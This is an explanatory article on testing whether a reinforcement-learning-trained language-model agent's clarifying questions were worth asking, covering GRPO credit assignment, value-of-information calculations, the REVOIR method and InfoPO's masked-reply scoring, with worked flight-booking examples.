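# Testing whether an AI agent's questions were worth asking during reinforcement learning

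## What does it mean for an agent's question to be worth asking?

A clarifying question is one that an agent asks its user to fill a gap in a request. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by searching, calling other software and writing replies. These agents often need to ask clarifying questions because people rarely spell out everything they want. Researchers have begun to train agents to ask by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. An agent trained this way can learn to ask good questions, but it can also learn to ask about everything or to stop asking, and researchers often can't tell from the reward alone which has happened.

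Suppose a user types "book me a flight next week". As Kong, Zhang and colleagues point out in *InfoPO* (2026), the request leaves out the date, the departure airport, the budget and how flexible the traveller is. The agent can pick a likely day and risk buying the wrong ticket, or it can ask. Asking which day the user wants to leave gives the agent a detail it needs for the booking, while asking whether the trip is for work takes up the user's time and may not change the ticket.

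Training takes thousands of such conversations, so a second language model, the user simulator, usually stands in for the person. Its prompt, which the agent cannot see, contains what the user really wants. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use OpenAI's GPT-4o as the simulator and keep it fixed throughout. Their agent can think privately, ask the user something, or give a final answer, which ends the conversation and brings the reward. They compute that reward mainly from the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. Kong and colleagues use a programming benchmark that scores the finished code by the share of hidden tests it passes.

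Some projects reward the question itself. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that can ask, reply or call an outside program. Another language model grades each question for relevance, clarity, specificity and similar qualities, and task success is not part of the reward. Success on a benchmark of booking conversations still rose from about 26% to 46%, so this grading evidently helps. But a grader that reads only the question and the conversation so far cannot tell how much the answer was worth. For example, "Which day would you like to leave?" is clear and relevant even when the agent could have found the day in the user's calendar.

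### Why one reward per attempt hides which question helped

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the user's request to the agent's last action. The usual training method in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The agent attempts the same task several times, and these attempts form a rollout group. Each rollout receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from it and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the rollout's advantage. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote in that rollout gets the same advantage. Training then makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory because it doesn't need a value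 function, a second network that estimates during an attempt how much reward to expect.

Suppose the agent attempts the flight booking five times, the group size that both Li and colleagues and Kong and colleagues use, and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for the right ticket and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.2 and each failure about −0.8. In one success, the agent asked which day the user wanted to leave and whether the trip was for work, and both questions receive +1.2. In one failure, the agent asked for the day, got it, and then typed the wrong airport code, so a good question receives −0.8. Kong and colleagues call such cases "honorable failures".

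Some of this noise averages out over many rollouts, because useful questions turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. But with five attempts per task, learning this way is slow. If all five attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task's outcome. At the start of training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Kong and colleagues found that this happened in 38% of rollout groups on UserGym, a suite of interactive tasks, and in 76% on τ²-Bench, a long customer-service benchmark.

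GRPO can assign credit to a single step only when several rollouts share exactly the same text up to that step and then diverge. The difference in their average rewards then estimates what the diverging step was worth. Li and colleagues, citing a 2025 result by Sullivan, note that conversations with a user rarely meet this condition. The agent words its first question differently each time, the simulator replies differently, and by the second turn no two rollouts match.

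### Scoring text and generating text

The amount of compute needed to test a question depends mostly on whether the language model has to produce text or rate text that already exists.

A model generates text by computing a probability for each possible next token, picking one, appending it and running again. An action of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 runs, one after another. When the model scores existing text, it reads the whole text in a single pass and returns the probability it would have given to each token. Adding up the logarithms of those probabilities gives the log-probability of the passage. Suppose the user has replied "Wednesday" and the model then gives a 90% probability to the word "Wednesday" in the booking command. With the reply removed from the context, the probability falls to 15%. The reply made the word six times as likely, a difference of about 1.8 in natural logarithms.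 Measuring this takes two scoring passes and doesn't require a new conversation.

Scoring can show that the recorded booking would have been less likely without the reply, but not what the agent would have done instead. Finding that out requires new actions from the agent, possibly new replies from the simulator, and a new reward from the environment.

### The value of information

Decision theorists worked out how to value information long before language models existed. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, credit Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* with the first detailed account. Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, argued that we can assign a numerical value to removing or reducing any uncertainty if we consider both the probabilities and the economic stakes.

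The value of information is the expected gain in reward from learning something before acting, compared with acting now. The net value of a question subtracts the cost of asking and answering:

$$\text{Net value}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a, y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a] - c$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y$ an answer the user might give, $a$ an action, $R$ the task reward and $c$ the cost. The first term is the expected reward of the best action after the answer, averaged over all the answers that might come. The second is the expected reward of the best action now. (Because of that averaging, a question can be worth asking even though the particular answer turns out to be worth nothing.)

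Suppose an agent is booking a ticket and is unsure only about which day the user wants to leave. It assigns a probability of 50% to Monday, 30% to Tuesday and 20% to Wednesday, and it gets a reward of 1 for booking the right day and 0 otherwise. Booking Monday without asking has an expected reward of 0.5. If the agent asks for the day and gets a truthful answer, it books the right day and gets 1. The value of information is therefore 0.5, and a penalty of 0.1 for asking reduces the net value to 0.4. Asking whether the trip is for work leaves the expected reward at 0.5 if the reply would change neither the probabilities of the days nor the choice of ticket. That question has a value of 0 before the penalty and −0.1 after it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general condition that an answer has no positive value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, what it has permission to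 do, or the value of its later actions. Permission matters because an agent may be sure of the date and still need the user's approval before it charges a card.

The value of a question depends on the stakes, through $R$. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent two guessing tasks, both with a cost of 0.05 per question. Identifying one of 100 animals earned 1, and identifying one of 15 diseases earned 10. On the disease task, the agent kept asking for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped, because a small rise in the chance of a correct diagnosis was worth more than the cost of another question.

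Information gain, applied to the agent's belief about what the user wants, measures how far an answer shifts that belief, whether or not the shift affects the reward. If the agent thinks a trip is equally likely to be for work or leisure, asking which it is provides one bit of information but may still be worth nothing. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, criticise earlier methods of choosing questions for ignoring whether the answer affects the reward. Their assistant asks only when the value of the answer, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting. On ADAPT, a household-planning benchmark, it satisfied 56–59% of user preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask, which satisfied 44%.

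An agent can also get information by acting. If the user can easily correct a wrong booking, the agent learns the date whether it asks first or books right away. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore add the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting now, and their assistant then often calculates that asking first has no advantage.

Papers also combine the terms of the formula differently. Dong and colleagues define the value of information as the first term minus the second. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the name for the first term alone and make the comparison afterwards. *Proactive Service Agents* subtracts both the second term and the cost. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* contrasts two older definitions, the expected rise in utility, which it associates with Raiffa and Schlaifer, and the most a person should pay for the information, which it associates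 with Howard. These two coincide for a risk-neutral decision maker, such as an agent that maximises average reward net of costs.

Poh and Horvitz (1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, prove that free, perfect information never lowers the best achievable expected utility, because choosing the best action separately for each state of the world can do no worse than committing to one action for all of them. The proof assumes a decision maker who uses the information well, or at least ignores it when it is useless. Small language models don't reliably do this, so the result may not apply to them. When Li and colleagues had an untrained Qwen2.5-7B answer financial questions directly, it scored 0.312 out of 1. With a prompt that made it ask something first every time, it scored 0.177, though some of that drop may come from the poor questions that a fixed template produces.

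An agent can use the formula to estimate a question's value before asking it. In the method of Dong and colleagues, the model writes down probabilities for what the user might want, lists the possible replies to each candidate question, updates the probabilities for each reply, and averages the value of the best action across the replies. The method allows only yes/no or multiple-choice questions, which keeps the list of replies short. The estimate depends on the model's own probabilities, which were fairly accurate for animals and less accurate for diseases.

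### Three tests, and three comparisons that are easy to confuse

A training run instead produces recorded rollouts, each with one answer and one outcome, and a researcher can try to recover part of the formula from them. One test measures how much the answer changed the agent's next action, and a close variant measures how much the answer moved a model towards the correct result. A second test checks whether the agent would have succeeded without asking. The third checks across many tasks whether the agent asks more often where its measured uncertainty is higher.

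Suppose the agent asked "Which day?", the user said "Wednesday", and the agent booked Wednesday. Tests of individual questions compare what happened with a version of events that leaves something out, and what it leaves out matters a great deal.

A masked-answer comparison keeps the agent's question but removes or replaces the reply. A model scores the same fixed text with and without the real reply, and the difference measures what the reply added once the agent had asked. Li and colleagues blank out the reply and use a frozen reference model, a copy that training does not update, to score the correct answer. Kong and colleagues replace the reply with "No information found" and score the agent's own next action. If the agent asks "Shall I book Wednesday?" and the user says yes, the question still contains "Wednesday" after the reply is masked. The model might then find a Wednesday booking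 likely even without the reply, so the difference would be small even though the exchange had settled the matter.

Deleting both the question and the reply closes that leak. The model then scores the booking as though nobody had mentioned a day, and the difference from the original score measures the combined effect of the question and reply, including anything the agent worked out while phrasing the question. Both kinds of removal also introduce a more trivial distortion. If the agent's next message begins by thanking the user for the date, those words become improbable without the reply, a change that has nothing to do with the booking.

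A no-ask rerun returns to the moment before the question, blocks it, and lets the agent generate new text from there to the end. The agent may guess Monday, check the user's calendar, or rephrase the question unless the researcher blocks every question. The final reward measures how well it did.

These comparisons can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose the calendar shows a meeting at the destination early on Thursday. When the reply is masked, the probability of the recorded Wednesday booking drops sharply, so the question gets a high score. In the rerun, the agent opens the calendar, books Wednesday and earns the full reward. The reply led to the original booking, but the agent could have made the same booking without it.

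### Why counting questions is not enough

An agent's overall asking rate is a poor measure of whether its questions were worth asking, as results from Li and colleagues show. They prompted an untrained Qwen2.5-7B to choose between asking and answering on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. It asked on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. A model of the same type and size, trained with their method, asked on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. About 16% of the dataset is ambiguous, so if the test questions follow that proportion, the untrained model asked on roughly 40% of all questions and the trained one on roughly 36%. Although these overall rates are close, the selectivity gap, which is the asking rate on underspecified tasks minus the rate on fully specified ones, rose from −8 points to +61, and the answer score rose from 0.48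 to 0.80.

There is also no single correct number of questions to aim for. Dong and colleagues tested agents that always ask a fixed number of questions on a mixture of the animal and disease tasks, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept the tasks and model the same and varied only the penalty per question, which represents the user's time. The best fixed number was fifteen questions at a penalty of 0.01, five at 0.05, and zero at 0.20.

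## Can a question be worth asking if its answer changes nothing?

Suppose a user asks for "the usual flight to Boston". By default, the agent takes this to mean the Monday morning flight, which is right with probability 0.8. The agent gets a reward of 1 for booking the right ticket and 0 for the wrong one, and asking subtracts 0.05. If the agent books without asking, its expected reward is 0.8. If it asks and the user answers truthfully, it always books the right ticket and gets 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The net value of the question is 0.15, so the agent should ask.

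Four times in five, though, the user only confirms the default. The agent then books the ticket it would have booked anyway, and the realised value of the question, after its cost, is −0.05. One time in five the user names another flight, and the realised value is 0.95. The average over the possible answers is

$$0.8 \times (-0.05) + 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.15$$

The question is worth asking even when its answer changes nothing, because a different answer would have changed the booking.

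Statisticians define the value of a single answer in two ways. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) defines it as the actual reduction in loss from using the new data. Because this reduction depends on facts the decision maker doesn't yet know, analysts usually average it over the possible data and facts, then compare the average with the cost of the data. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) defines it as the expected gain from switching to the best decision given one observation. The two definitions can disagree when an answer is wrong. If a distracted user says "Tuesday" but means Monday, the agent swaps the right ticket for the wrong one, and the actual value of the answer is −1 before any penalty for asking. Under the agent's updated probabilities, no answer can have a negative expected value, because the agent switches only when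 switching looks better. Tests that use the final reward measure the actual value.

### Judging questions one at a time

Suppose a training pipeline labels each question +1 if the answer changed the booking and −1 if it didn't. The Boston question gets +1 one time in five, so its average label is −0.6, and training on these labels would teach the agent to stop asking it. Its average realised value is +0.15, which correctly favours asking because it includes how much the agent gained when the answer mattered.

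A single confirmation also can't distinguish a sensible check from a pointless question. Asking whether the trip is for work, when no reply would affect the ticket, has a realised value of −0.05 every time. The Boston question has the same realised value four times in five. Over a hundred independent bookings of this kind, however, the Boston question averages about 0.15, with a standard error of 0.04, which clearly distinguishes it from the work question. Five bookings are too few, because there is about a one-in-three chance that the user confirms the default in all of them.

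The questions being averaged have to be ones the agent asked with similar prior knowledge. If the default is right 99% of the time, the same question has a net value of −0.04. Pooling equal numbers of these questions and the Boston ones gives a positive average of 0.055, even though half of the questions wasted the user's time. Grouping questions by their answers doesn't work either, because a group of only confirmations will always show a loss.

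### When an informative answer is worth nothing

An answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without changing the best action. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. If the agent thinks four airlines are equally likely to be the user's favourite, asking which one it is provides two bits of information but doesn't help the agent choose. Asking whether the user must arrive before noon provides at most one bit, but it can determine which flight to book.

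Some methods still choose questions by information gain, which an agent can calculate without estimating rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for example, scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal.

Tuisov (2026) proves in *Search as Computation Allocation*, a paper on how search algorithms should allocate computation, that counting only information about the right decision isn't enough to fix the airline problem. In a travel version of the proof, an agent has to choose a seat and an airport. The user is equally likely to want an aisle or a window seat, and choosing the wrong one incurs a loss of 0.01. The obvious airport is right with probability 0.9, and choosing the wrong airport incurs a loss of 1.

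| Question | Information gain about the right booking | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Aisle or window? | 1 bit | 0.005 |
| Which airport? | 0.47 bits | 0.1 |

An agent that maximises information gain asks about the seat, which is worth a twentieth as much. Making the seat matter less can bring this ratio arbitrarily close to zero.

The answer to the airport question also usually confirms the default. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) calculates what a very small amount of information is worth to people in different situations. It is generally worth nothing to someone already confident in a decision, because it can't change their mind. The exception is a rare signal strong enough to reverse the decision by itself, such as "no, the other airport."

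Information gain and value of information do coincide in one case. If the agent's task is to state probabilities and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, then Tuisov shows that the two are equal for a single question. For other tasks there is only an upper limit:

$$\text{Value of information} \le L_{\max}\sqrt{I/2}$$

Here $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss and $I$ is the expected information gain, in nats (natural-logarithm units), about everything the reward depends on. With rewards between 0 and 1, a question with an information gain below 0.005 nats is worth less than 0.05. If the penalty for asking is 0.05, the agent can rule that question out without estimating rewards. A high information gain doesn't show that a question is worth asking.

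### How an agent can estimate the value before asking

Before an agent asks a question, it has no answers to average over, so it has to simulate them. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this with a method called REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning). A single language model performs every step, without being trained for the task. One of their test questions is "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake.

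REVOIR starts by listing up to five hypotheses about what the user means. The model rates each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation so far, and the method turns these ratings into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the 1947 film gets a weight of 0.7 and the remake gets 0.3.

It then estimates the value of answering now. The model drafts the answer it would give and rates it against each hypothesis. "Edmund Gwenn" gets 1 if the user means the 1947 film and 0 if the user means the remake, so the weighted average is 0.7.

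Next, the model proposes five questions. For each question, it writes the reply a user would give under each hypothesis. After each simulated reply, it updates the hypotheses' weights, drafts a new answer and rates it. For "Which version?", the simulated replies are "1947" and "1994", both new answers are right, and the average rating is 1. For "Did you see it recently?", the average stays at 0.7.

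Finally, REVOIR subtracts a length penalty for the messages and compares the best question with answering now. The penalty is zero up to a word budget, then rises with every extra word. REVOIR asks the question only if asking scores higher than answering now, and it repeats the whole procedure after the user's real reply, for up to ten questions. It can also draft several answers after each simulated reply and keep the best one, but in these experiments it drafted only one, to save computation.

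Dong and colleagues make the same comparison with fixed lists of possible intents, actions and replies. For a question such as "Is it a mammal?", the model estimates how likely a "yes" would be for each animal, and the method weights these estimates by each animal's current probability to get the overall chance of a "yes". To get the animals' probabilities after a "yes", the method adds the imaginary exchange to the conversation and prompts the model for a new set, rather than calculating them with Bayes' rule. In the guessing tasks, the reward for a correct guess is known in advance, so unlike REVOIR, the method doesn't need a model to rate the outcome. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, which is its value minus a penalty for asking, and stops when no question's net value is above zero. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations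 of task, model and penalty.

### What REVOIR gained over information gain

CondAmbigQA contains 2,000 ambiguous questions, with a correct answer for each possible meaning. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two versions that share its hypotheses and prompts. One replaces the estimated reward with information gain about the user's intent and keeps the message costs. The other ignores costs and asks until the concentration of its weights reaches a threshold tuned on separate data. The table gives their results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The agent's answer ends the conversation in the left columns, while the user can correct a wrong answer in the right columns.

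| Method | Questions | Score | Questions (corrections allowed) | Corrections | Score (corrections allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |
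| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

The versions differ little in score but more in how many questions they ask. A language model awarded the scores, and in the 57 cases where human annotators preferred one of two answers, it scored the same answer higher in 41, so a gap of 0.01 means little by itself. With a generous budget, the information-gain version kept asking after its answers had stopped improving, because each further question still reduced its uncertainty. When the user could correct mistakes, its best setting scored 0.577, slightly above REVOIR's best of 0.569, but took 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR. With GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, the information-gain and entropy versions came close to REVOIR's score when the answer ended the conversation, but asked 1.3 to 2.8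 times as many questions.

Two other results qualify REVOIR's success. A simpler method, which samples 20 possible next messages from Llama-3.1-8B and takes a vote on whether to ask, scored 0.564 when the answer ended the conversation. REVOIR scored lower at every budget, but it used at most 22,000 tokens per conversation, compared with about 74,000 for the simpler method. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat every method that asked questions when it answered at once with more than minimal reasoning. It listed the Santas from as many versions as it could. The scoring doesn't penalise length, so asking gains little when one answer can cover every meaning.

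Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not test an information-gain or entropy version on ADAPT, the household-planning benchmark, so the results there can't show which way of valuing questions is better. An agent that always asks put 22 questions to each user and satisfied 52% of the preferences of one group of users. REVOIR asked about two and satisfied 59% when it had example profiles that included those users. Without any examples it satisfied 51.5%, so for that group, asking two questions worked about as well as asking 22, and the higher score came with the examples.

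### When the user can correct a mistake

Suppose that in the Boston booking, the user can have a wrong ticket changed, which reduces the reward by 0.1. Booking at once now has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, while asking first still gives 0.95. The net value of the question has fallen from 0.15 to −0.03, although the agent is as uncertain as before. The user has to answer a question every time, but has to make a correction only when the default was wrong. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile only if a correction reduces the reward by more than 0.25. That might be true of a non-refundable ticket, but it is rarely true of a wrong film title.

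When REVOIR allows for corrections, it estimates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight (0.3 in the Santa example) and simulates what the agent would answer after being corrected. With the smallest word budget, this cut its questions from 1.9 to 1.0 per conversation, though corrections brought the total to 2.2. With the largest budget, the total of questions and corrections fell from 5.6 to 3.9. The totals for the information-gain and entropy versions rose. The information-gain version also anticipates corrections, but it values them by how much they would reduce its uncertainty, not by how much they would improve the answer. The entropy version cannot compare the value of a correction with that of a question. Acting early does so well here partly because short corrections carry no penalty and the user tolerates up to five, though people may be less patient.

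### Where the estimates go wrong

Both methods assume the agent will act as soon as it gets a reply, so they look only one question ahead. Suppose there are four flights, one in the morning and one in the evening on both Monday and Tuesday, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Booking the right flight gives a reward of 1 and booking a wrong one gives 0, but the agent can also buy a flexible ticket that always gives 0.6. Asking for the day narrows the choice to two flights, and picking one of them has an expected reward of 0.5. The agent would still buy the flexible ticket, so the question's estimated value is zero. The same is true of asking only for the time of day. Asking both questions would let the agent book the right flight for a reward of 0.9 after deductions for asking, but an agent that looks one question ahead asks neither. An agent that maximises information gain would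 ask both, since each provides one bit. Tuisov describes the same failure in tree search, where a step with no immediate value can make valuable later steps possible.

An overconfident model asks too few questions. If the model gives the Monday flight a probability of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.8, it estimates the gain from asking at 0.05. That only equals the penalty for asking, so it doesn't ask and misses a net gain of 0.15.

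A model can also overvalue a useless question because it updates its probabilities incorrectly. Suppose it gives Monday a probability of 0.5 and considers asking whether the trip is for work. It simulates the reply "work" and raises Monday to 0.7, then simulates "leisure" and again raises Monday to 0.7. It therefore estimates the question's value at 0.2, even though the answer changes nothing. *Martingale Score* (2025) explains that a Bayesian's updated probabilities must average out to the original one, which rules out this error. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues rely on this property to prove that an answer can't lower the expected reward, but neither method ensures that the model's updates have it. A developer could check for the error by averaging the simulated probabilities and comparing the result with the original probability.

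*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs within a conversation. Models that could reason at length and run code did far better, and came close to the correct answer even on problems with no exact formula. That is encouraging for large models, but REVOIR ran GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning switched off. The reasoning models also got their best results in synthetic experiments where the starting probabilities and the reliability of the evidence were fixed in advance, whereas an agent talking to a user has to guess both.

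How the model represents its beliefs can matter more than how many questions it asks. On ADAPT, REVOIR without examples satisfied 35% of preferences when each hypothesis was a complete profile of the user, and 51.5% when it kept a separate probability for each preference. It asked roughly two questions in both cases. The separate probabilities also guided the cooking plan, so better questions may account for only part of the gain.

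REVOIR has to estimate the reward as well. The model that rates its draft answers isn't given the correct answer, so it can check whether a draft addresses the user's meaning but can't check the facts against a reference. If the model is wrong about who starred in the remake, REVOIR still gives full value to a question that leads to the wrong name.

Errors of this kind don't simply cancel out, because the agent picks the highest estimate. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (Goda, 2018) shows that the maximum of several noisy averages is too high on average. This inflates both the estimated reward after the answer and the estimated reward of acting now, so the bias in their difference can go either way. Choosing the best of several questions adds another maximum, which biases the agent towards asking. Suppose five questions are all worthless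 and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the five estimates will average about 0.058, enough to justify asking a question when the penalty for asking is 0.05.

Dong and colleagues' agent seems to have overestimated how much its questions would help. When each question carried a penalty of 0.20, the agent earned −0.96 on the mixed guessing tasks, while an agent that never asked earned 0. An agent with accurate estimates asks only when it expects to gain more than the penalty, so on average it shouldn't do worse than one that acts immediately.

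Even an accurate estimate of a question's value goes out of date during training. Huang and colleagues define that value by comparing the reward the current agent, rather than an ideal one, would earn with and without the question. Training may make the agent better at using replies or better at managing without them, so the value of the same question at the same point in the same conversation can rise or fall.

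## Did the answer change what the agent did next?

InfoPO (Information-Driven Policy Optimization), a training method from Kong and colleagues, tests a question by measuring how much the reply affected the agent's next action. It compares the original conversation with a copy in which the reply is masked, so it needs no new conversation.

Say the agent asks which Boston flight the user means, the user replies "the Tuesday one", and the agent sends a command that books the Tuesday flight. InfoPO takes that command as recorded and computes the probability that the agent's own model gives to each of its tokens with the reply in the context. It then replaces the reply with "No information found." and scores the same tokens again. The question's score is the difference in log-probability, averaged over the tokens:

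$$r_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the next action, $p_k$ is the probability that the model, at its current stage of training, gives token $k$ after the real reply, and $q_k$ is the probability it gives the same token after the placeholder. The model generates nothing new in either pass, so chance variation in its wording can't affect the difference. A positive score means the reply made the recorded action more likely.

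InfoPO scores search results and other tool outputs in the same way, and credits each score to the action that produced the output. The last action of a rollout gets no score because no output follows it. InfoPO standardises the scores across all turns in a rollout group and adds them to the usual advantage, with more weight when the task rewards in the group are nearly equal. This lets the agent learn even from a group in which every attempt failed.

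### How the agent's confidence affects the score

In the Boston example, the user wants the default Monday flight with probability 0.8 and another flight with probability 0.2. For simplicity, we treat the choice of flight as a single token and assume that the agent always follows the reply. If the model would book the two flights with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 without the reply, a confirming reply raises the probability of the recorded booking from 0.8 to 1. It scores ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, so even a confirmation gets a little credit. A correcting reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 1 and scores 1.61 nats. The average over the possible replies, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.50 nats.

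Now suppose the model already has a 99% chance of choosing Monday. The user's preferences are the same as before, but the scores are very different.

| Probability of booking Monday without the reply | Score if the user confirms | Score if the user corrects | Average score | Average gain in reward from the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

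The last column assumes that an agent without the reply picks each flight with the stated probability. The first agent would then get the right ticket 68% of the time and the second 79% of the time. With the reply, both would get it 100% of the time. The more confident agent therefore gains less from asking, yet its average score is almost twice as high. Its score is close to zero when the user confirms the default, which happens four times in five.

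The same question can therefore earn a different score later in training just because the agent has become more or less confident. Li and colleagues warn that a reward computed with the model under training can drift this way, and they use a frozen reference model instead. But a reward computed with a frozen model doesn't measure whether the current agent used the reply.

Standardising the scores within each rollout group can also reverse which action they favour. All attempts in a group involve the same simulated user with the same hidden preference, so the user either confirms the default in every attempt or corrects it in every attempt. Suppose each attempt contains this question, which averages 0.50 over many tasks, and a calendar lookup that always scores 0.40. Within a group, the question's standardised score is −1 if the user confirms the default and +1 if the user corrects it. Its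 average over many tasks is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, so this part of the training signal favours the lookup, though the task reward may still favour the question.

### What the score measures on average

Kong and colleagues prove that the expected score equals a mutual information:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = I(O_t; A_{t+1} \mid H_t)$$

The right-hand side measures how much, on average, learning the reply $O_t$ would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the agent's next action $A_{t+1}$, given the conversation so far, $H_t$. In the Boston example, an observer who gives the two bookings probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 before the reply can predict the booking exactly after seeing it, so the reply removes 0.50 nats of uncertainty. This is information gain about what the agent will do, not about what the user wants.

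A second theorem connects the score to success. If the user's goal is equally likely to be any of $M$ possibilities, an agent that identifies it with probability at least $1-\delta$ must accumulate an expected total score of at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta \log(M-1)$$

over the conversation, where $h(\delta)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\delta$. With four equally likely flights and a 90% success rate, the minimum is 0.95 nats. Reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee success, though. An agent that books the evening flight whenever the user asks for the morning one, and the reverse, accumulates 1.39 nats and never books the right flight.

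The proofs also differ from the training formula in two ways. They compare the agent's behaviour after the actual reply with its average behaviour over all the replies that might have come, weighted by their probabilities. The training formula uses its behaviour after "No information found." instead. Leaving aside the division by length, the expected score is then

$$I(O_t; A_{t+1} \mid H_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{\pi} \,\|\, \pi_\varnothing)$$

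where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average behaviour and $\pi_\varnothing$ is the behaviour after the placeholder. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. It is never negative, so the placeholder can only inflate the expected score. For the agent that was 99% set on Monday, the mutual information is still 0.50, and the divergence contributes the other 0.43.

The divergence can be much larger if the placeholder leads the agent to try again. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment that hid an error message from an agent working on a computer. In all nine trials, the agent ran another command and got the same error. When it could see the message, it never repeated the error. An agent that reads "No information found." may likewise repeat its question.

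Suppose it would do so with probability 0.9, and would otherwise book Monday with probability 0.08 and the other flight with probability 0.02. If the agent asks whether the trip is for work, it then books Monday with probability 0.8 and the other flight with probability 0.2, whichever reply it gets. The reply has no influence on the choice, so the mutual information is zero. But each booking is ten times as likely as it was after the placeholder, so the question scores ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which is more than a genuine correction scored in the first row of the table.

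The training formula also departs from the proofs by dividing the difference in log-probability by the number of tokens in the action. This stops long messages from scoring high just because they contain more tokens, but it also reduces the effect of the few tokens that depend on the reply. If only the choice of flight depends on the reply, a correction of 1.61 nats scores 0.040 in a 40-token command, while a confirmation of 0.22 nats scores 0.045 in a 5-token one. The minimum total needed for success doesn't apply to these divided scores.

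### Earlier tests of influence

Researchers measured this kind of influence among small game-playing agents before anyone applied it to language models. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents that could exchange symbols while playing simple games. Some agents' messages predicted their own next moves, which looked like communication, but had no effect on the other player. The researchers therefore proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication, which tries each possible message and calculates how the listener's next action depends on it. They also warned against pooling data from different situations. If the same message should lead to opposite moves in different games, the pooled counts can show no relationship even though the listener uses every message. InfoPO avoids this mistake because it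 compares two versions of the same conversation.

A year earlier, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had used influence as a reward in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their method replaces an agent's action or message with several alternatives, averages the other agent's action probabilities over them, and measures how far the actual probabilities are from that average. The InfoPO theorem requires this same average, which is easier to compute when the messages come from a short list of symbols. For replies in ordinary language, a researcher would have to sample alternatives from the user simulator and score the action with each one.

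Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, approximate the average with less computation. They feed the listener zeros in place of the messages, much as InfoPO inserts a placeholder, but they also train a separate output to match the listener's average behaviour when it receives messages. InfoPO has no such training step, so its model isn't trained to match the average when it sees "No information found."

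### How Kong and colleagues checked the score

Small changes in wording can strongly affect how a language model responds, so Kong and colleagues compared four placeholders. The mean score was 0.207 with "No information found.", 0.193 with "Empty observation.", 0.220 with random tokens and 0.205 with a repeated filler token. None of the differences from the default was statistically significant. The wording seems to matter little on average, though scores on individual questions could still differ widely. All four placeholders also leave the agent without a usable reply, so any of them might prompt it to ask again. The study did not average over plausible replies, which would have tested the gap between the theorem and the training formula.

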